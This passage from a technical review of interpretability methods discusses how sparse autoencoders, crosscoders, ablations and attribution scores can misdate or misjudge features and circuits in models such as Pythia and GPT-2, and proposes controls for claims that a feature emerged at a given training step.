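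SAEs with the standard size penalty do not have this problem, because two partly aligned features need a total activity of 167, while one aligned feature needs 100. The same penalty distorts a crosscoder's dates. BatchTopK corrects them, but only 10–18% of the top 50 features from BatchTopK SAEs on the three Pythia models recurred across seeds. Anyone who switches to BatchTopK should also deal with the dominant direction.

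The choice of ranking also affects later experiments. Delisle and Tan selected five of the top 50 features and changed their activity to try to make Pythia-1.4B switch between "is" and "are". Features selected from the original ranking never produced the switch, while those from the corrected rankings did in 32–38% of cases. Studies that rank features by their effect on the verb are probably less affected by this problem than those that use the general loss. The unreadable carriers that caused nearly all the damage in Pythia-160M came from Top-k SAEs, so they are worth checking with a corrected ranking.

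### Tests with known features

On artificial data, researchers can check an SAE's features against the directions that generated the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activity from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When every direction was equally common, a Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but three other designs recovered almost none. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, Top-k recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in that case. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common.

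Researchers can also misdate a feature that the model uses rarely at first and more often later in training, because the feature may enter the dictionary long after the model first had it.

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with the standard penalty on 256 known directions in 64 dimensions. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no SAE recovered all the directions, which required a separate match for each one with a cosine of at least 0.95. That is a strict test, but even counted individually, only 0.42% of the directions had such a match. Doubling the training time for one group of 20 SAEs barely helped.

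Other synthetic tests have gone better. Heap and colleagues recovered known features almost perfectly when they chose the right penalty. Korznikov and colleagues say that earlier tests typically used about two features per dimension, while theirs used 32. Nobody can count the true features of a language model, so it is hard to say which test is more realistic.

Counting features may also overstate how much a model has learned. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that an SAE can use dozens of features to cover a single property that varies around a circle. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million features captured only 3 million distinct properties. The researchers do not know whether this happens in real models, and it did not happen in artificial data where the property's strength also varied. Still,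 the number of features could rise after step 1,000 without an equal rise in the number of things the model represents.

### Circuits without a dictionary

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping about 200 neurons and replacing the others with their averages preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing only those 200 with their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller than circuits of neurons.

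Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs, partly because they measured the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons. Measuring each neuron before this mixing made neuron circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the improvement came from RelP, an attribution method that replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it computes gradients. With integrated gradients instead, as in Ge and colleagues' work and *Crosscoding Through Time*, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

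A neuron also keeps its number throughout training, so it can be tracked without matching features between checkpoints, and there is no sparsity penalty or reconstruction error. Yao and colleagues relied on this when they tracked neurons for agreement in Pythia. But a neuron can change function between checkpoints, and a list of 200 neurons that each respond to several things is harder to interpret than a feature for plural nouns. Arora and colleagues tested a finished model on simple template sentences, so their result does not show that neurons are the better unit for every ability or stage of training.

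### What probes, seeds and causal tests can settle

Probes can detect a feature that a crosscoder has shrunk to zero, because they use the model's activations directly. They are less useful for showing that a dictionary has found the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with output directions fixed at random values. At one sparsity level, the best single feature for each concept, such as a text's sentiment or language, identified it with 70% accuracy, the same as in a fully trained SAE. With about 74,000 features to choose from, almost any concept will match at least one by chance.

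Agreement across seeds is a better test of whether a feature is real. Most of the plausibly labelled features from the randomly initialised GPT-2 failed this test. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries for trained GPT-2 from the features that recurred most often across SAEs. After brief further training, these dictionaries reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. But comparing seeds cannot reveal an error that every dictionary makes. If the penalty shrinks a weak early feature to zero, it will probably do so in every run, and every run will then give the same wrong date for when the feature appeared.

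A causal test can avoid labels. The Gemma researchers added features that seemed specific to the chat model to the base model's activity, passed the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's own predictions. They split the features in half by how chat-specific their decoder norms were. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap early in a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the standard penalty, the norms did not identify the more useful half, but Latent Scaling did. The same test could compare neighbouring checkpoints, as long as the feature directions had not rotated much between them.

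Korznikov and colleagues found that some causal tests are too easy. One test edits a model's activations to change a city's country without changing its language. SAEs whose output directions had to stay near their random starting values scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. However, the directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so training could add a perpendicular component up to 0.75 times as large as the component along the original direction. SAEs with completely fixed directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62. Learning the directions therefore helps, but a good score does not show that the SAE has recovered the model's features.

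### Controls for a claim of emergence

A claim that a feature emerged at step N should pass these controls:

1. The feature recurs in several dictionaries trained on the same checkpoints with different seeds, and its date stays about the same. Counts of new and lost features exceed the differences between two dictionaries trained on one checkpoint.
2. The date survives reasonable changes to the presence threshold, the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size.
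3. A new probe at each checkpoint finds little sign of the property before step N. Its labels come from outside the dictionary, for instance from a list of plural nouns, and its accuracy at step N clearly exceeds that at step 0 and in a randomised copy of the model.
4. Neither the reconstruction error nor a combination of other features already contains the feature at the preceding checkpoints.
5. The feature and its measured importance remain after the researchers remove the dominant activation direction.
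6. Ablating the feature has little effect just before step N and a larger one afterwards, compared with ablating other features that fire equally often.
7. The feature appears at a similar point in models trained with other seeds, and the claim gives a range of steps no narrower than the gap between checkpoints.

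## How much an ablation result proves

Most claims about what a feature or circuit does at a given checkpoint rest on ablation. An ablation can understate or overstate a component's importance, even when the component is clearly part of the model. It also gives no direct evidence of how the model acquired the component.

### Compensation by later layers

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the predicted token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers. It should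 usually be at least as large, because a layer can also raise the logit through its effect on later layers.

The later layers compensated for the ablation, an effect researchers call self-repair. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. When middle layers were ablated, such changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

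Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text, in Pythia and other models. They measured it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair varied too much from token to token for a fixed correction to work, and on some tokens the prediction improved after the ablation. Rushing and Nanda still expect ablation to find most of the important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. They also report anecdotally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired. If so, ablations of the induction circuit are more trustworthy than most.

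Ablating a head can have a small total effect because a backup takes over, or because a later component always cancels part of what the head adds. Suppose the head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Ablating the head then lowers the logit by 0.3, which is a fair measure of the head's net contribution. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally lower the predicted name's logit account for 39% of the self-repair in one GPT-2 circuit.

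Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancelling explains self-repair in general. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they gradually weakened and then reversed an internal signal for whether a statement is true. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a dormant backup should stay flat and then switch on. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal. They studied only one task and picked directions whose outputs favour or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so dormant backups could still exist elsewhere.

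### Two heads that do the same job

A simple invented model shows how redundancy affects each test. Heads A and B both carry the subject's number to the position before the verb. Each sends +1 for a singular subject, −1 for a plural one, and 0 when researchers replace its activity with its average. Later layers add the two signals but cap the total:

agreement gap = 4 × (A + B, limited to the range from −1 to +1)

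| Intervention on a singular sentence | A + B | Agreement gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | +4 | |
| Average out A | 1 | +4 | necessity of A: 0% |
| Average out both heads | 0 | 0 | necessity of the pair: 100% |
| Keep A and average out B | 1 | +4 | keep-only sufficiency of A: 100% |
| Give A its activity from the plural sentence | 0 | 0 | swap-in sufficiency of A: 50% |

Head B gets the same scores. Each head is sufficient by the keep-only test, and neither is necessary on its own, but the model needs at least one of them to do the task. A researcher who averaged out one head at a time would leave both out of the circuit. The swap does show that A matters, because A's output now conflicts with B's.

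In GPT-2 small, backup heads partly compensate when the main heads are removed from the circuit for indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Three heads contribute most to predicting that name. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed them in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

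Testing every combination of heads is impractical. Pythia-1B has 128 heads, which form 8,128 pairs and 341,376 groups of three. Gong and colleagues instead remove a known set of heads and look for others whose ablation now matters more:

growth = effect of ablating a head after removing the known set − effect of ablating it in the intact model

This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ablating heads one at a time in the intact model. To use it, researchers must already know the main heads. In a broader test covering four kinds of mechanism, its ranking usually agreed with the measured repair, but only weakly (average rank correlation 0.12).

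The same check would help to interpret the change of attention heads that Yao and colleagues found in subject-verb agreement. The change is probably real, because averaging out L13 H7 in Pythia-1B removes 67% of the agreement gap, and the remaining heads seem able to supply only about a third of it. But the original leading head's low score may exaggerate its decline if L13 H7 has made it partly redundant. Measuring the original head again with L13 H7 removed would show by how much.

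### The choice of replacement value

An ablation's result also depends on what researchers put in the component's place. In the original keep-only test, the GPT-2 circuit preserved 87% of the model's lead for the correct name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Scores were lower when they used activity from another prompt instead of an average. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score was well above 100%. Other variants gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name higher.

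The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's leads are 3.0 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 85%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Miller and colleagues found large differences between individual prompts in the real data, so a circuit with a good average can still explain the model's behavior poorly on many prompts.

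Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One connection in it carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every text. Replacing the connection's activity with activity from another text therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information and makes the connection seem necessary. Both results are correct, and they conclude that a circuit is well defined only once researchers specify the ablation method.

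Ahmad and colleagues put the common replacement values on one scale. Adapted to agreement, it is

remaining signal = (replacement value − midpoint) / half the difference

The midpoint is halfway between the component's activities on the singular and plural sentences. The difference is its activity on the current sentence minus its activity on the other one. Suppose a neuron has activity 6 after a plural subject and 2 after a singular one:

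| Replacement | New activity | Remaining signal, plural sentence | Remaining signal, singular sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Average | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Swap | 2 or 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |

Zero ablation here gives a stronger singular signal than any singular noun does, rather than removing the signal. This harms predictions after plural subjects and helps them after singular ones.

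Zero ablation can distort comparisons between checkpoints. If a head adds the same vector to every sentence and that vector grows during training, zeroing the head may do more damage at later checkpoints even though the head's information about the subject has not changed. Yao and colleagues avoided this by using averages instead of zeros. *Crosscoding Through Time* estimates the effect of setting features to zero. Zero is a natural choice for a feature that is usually inactive, but less so for one active on most text.

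### States that no text produces

After an ablation, one component has a substitute value while the others still respond to the original sentence. This combination may not arise from any text, and training has not prepared the model for it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some self-repair is only a side effect of such states.

One cause is normalisation. Before calculating its output, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the division amplifies whatever remains. For one head in Pythia-160M's last layer, on the tokens where it contributed most, the stream shortened 91% of the time when the head's output was replaced with its output on other text, 99% when replaced with an average and 100% when replaced with zeros. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct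 effect. Ahmad and colleagues attribute to normalisation at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues reversed a signal instead of deleting it, and reversing a signal doesn't always shorten the stream.

Unfamiliar states can also make a component look more important than it is. Suppose a later neuron fires only when its input is above 5. It normally receives 7 from other components and −4 from the component under study, for a total of 3. Setting that component to zero raises the total to 7, so the neuron fires. If this disrupts the choice of verb, the component will seem necessary for agreement even though it carries no information about the subject.

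*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) reports a similar result in GPT-2 small. Heads were ablated by replacing their activity with activity from prompts in which no name is repeated. Ablating the 26 heads in the name circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads increased the lead when the circuit was intact but reduced it when the circuit was ablated. Part of the circuit's apparent importance therefore comes from how the other heads behave without it.

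An ablation result also depends on whether researchers damage a working run or repair a damaged one. Replacing one name-supplying head's activity in a working run lowered performance by 0.29 logits, while restoring its normal activity in a damaged run raised it by 2.58. For heads that detect the repeated name, damage had the larger effect, and restoring one alone did almost nothing because these heads depend on others. When all heads in GPT-2 small were ranked by each method, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.51.

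For subject-verb agreement, where the paired sentences differed by one word, the correlation was 0.996. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that the state of the other components matters less when the two inputs produce similar activity. The high correlation is reassuring for the agreement studies, which mostly use such pairs, but it doesn't rule out a backup head, because redundancy between two heads appears only when researchers change both.

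### When attribution and ablation disagree

An attribution score can be wrong even when the ablation it estimates would give a clear result. In the example with heads A and B, their sum is 2 and the cap is 1, so a slight change in A has no effect. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is the estimated effect of swapping A's activity, but the actual swap lowers the agreement gap from 4 to 0.

Attention can flatten in the same way. Suppose a head puts 99% of its weight on "keys" and 1% on one other word. The gradient predicts that lowering the match score for "keys" by 5 would reduce its weight by only 5 percentage points, but the weight actually falls from 99% to 40%.

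Integrated gradients, which average the gradient over the whole change, correct this when only one component changes. As A moves from +1 to −1, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 4 for the second. The average of 2, multiplied by the change of 2, gives the correct effect of 4. When several components change together, the scores divide up their joint effect and do not predict the effect of ablating each one alone. For example, if A and B both move from +1 to 0, each gets a score of 2, although averaging out either one alone has no effect.

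In the search for GPT-2's backup heads, three gradient methods ranked a backup above another head only 58–67% of the time. Actually ablating single heads gave 60%, so the gradient approximation was not the main problem. When Gong and colleagues compared gradient scores before and after removing the main heads, the figure rose to 94%, the same as for their ablation method.

Researchers often check an attribution ranking by ablating its top components, as Yao and colleagues did. This can reveal components that were ranked too high, but it misses important ones that were ranked too low, because only the top components are tested.

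### Several circuits can pass the same test

In the two-head example, keeping only A, only B or both preserves the full agreement gap, so all three circuits pass the keep-only test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined how often multiple circuits pass in networks small enough to check every candidate.

One network with two hidden layers of three neurons computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of this network, called circuits, each reproduced its output with zero error. Even within one circuit, there were several consistent ways to assign logical operations to the neurons.

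The researchers then started from possible algorithms for XOR, which can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". An algorithm matches the network if changing its internal values and making the corresponding changes to the neurons always lead to the same output. They tested two algorithms, and each matched perfectly in more than one place. Tests that swap internal values can therefore also fail to single out one explanation.

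Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation, while those who want to identify the one real mechanism could adopt stricter criteria or require several kinds of evidence. It is unclear how far the result extends to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, while researchers can test a language model on thousands of sentences, which should rule out more candidate circuits. But a language model also has vastly more possible circuits.

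Studies that search for a new circuit at every checkpoint may therefore find different circuits at steps 2,000 and 143,000 even if the mechanism has not changed. Repeating the search on a single checkpoint with different examples would show how much the result varies when the model stays the same. Applying the same test to the same heads throughout training, as Yao and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

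### From two checkpoints to a cause

Suppose every ablation is accurate, and feature F is necessary for agreement at step 2,000 while feature G is necessary at step 143,000. It is tempting to conclude that F developed into G or helped it form. But that claim is about what happens during training:

effect on training = strength of G after ordinary training − strength of G after training with F blocked

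Ablating saved checkpoints cannot measure this, because it does not change what the model learns next.

F might even have delayed G. Let f and g be the amounts that the two features contribute to the correct answer, with

loss = ½ · (1 − f − g)²

speed at which g grows = 1 − f − g

When G's strength g is zero, it grows at a speed of 1 if F is absent but only 0.1 if F's strength f is 0.9, because F has left little error for training to correct. G could still take over later if F faded for some other reason. A researcher would then find F necessary early and G necessary late, just as if F had helped G form. Shared neurons or a gradual shift from F to G would be consistent with F helping G form but would not prove it.

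The forked runs that Barez and colleagues describe could settle whether F contributes to G's formation. Researchers would block F before it forms in half of the continuations. In the other half, they would block an unrelated feature that affects the loss about equally, since any serious damage might delay G. They would also need to check that the model had not learned the same information in another direction. If G formed late or not at all only in the runs where F was blocked, F must have contributed. The case would be stronger if supplying F early made G form sooner. Published training interventions have mostly targeted attention patterns and training text instead of single features.

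The number of runs needed is a serious obstacle. Suppose G usually forms around step 18,000, with a standard deviation of 3,000 steps between runs, and blocking F delays it by 2,000 steps. By the standard formula, an experiment would need about 35 independent runs in each group to detect this delay 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. Forks that share a starting checkpoint and text order should vary less, so fewer runs might be enough. Yao and colleagues had ten seeds of Pythia-410M and one run of Pythia-1B.

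Other explanations are harder to rule out when checkpoints are far apart. In the main analysis of Pythia-1B in *Crosscoding Through Time*, the last two checkpoints are about 140,000 steps apart. A third feature could have formed and vanished between them, and G could have come from that feature instead of F. The order in which F and G formed can also be uncertain, because G may have begun to form well before it was strong enough to measure.

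F and G might also share a cause. Pythia's learning rate rises early in training and then declines. A high rate might favour F and a low rate might favour G, without either feature affecting the other. Running more seeds would not test this, because they all follow the same schedule and would show the same order. Researchers would have to vary the schedule as well as block F. With two schedules, each with and without F, the example above would take about 140 independent runs.
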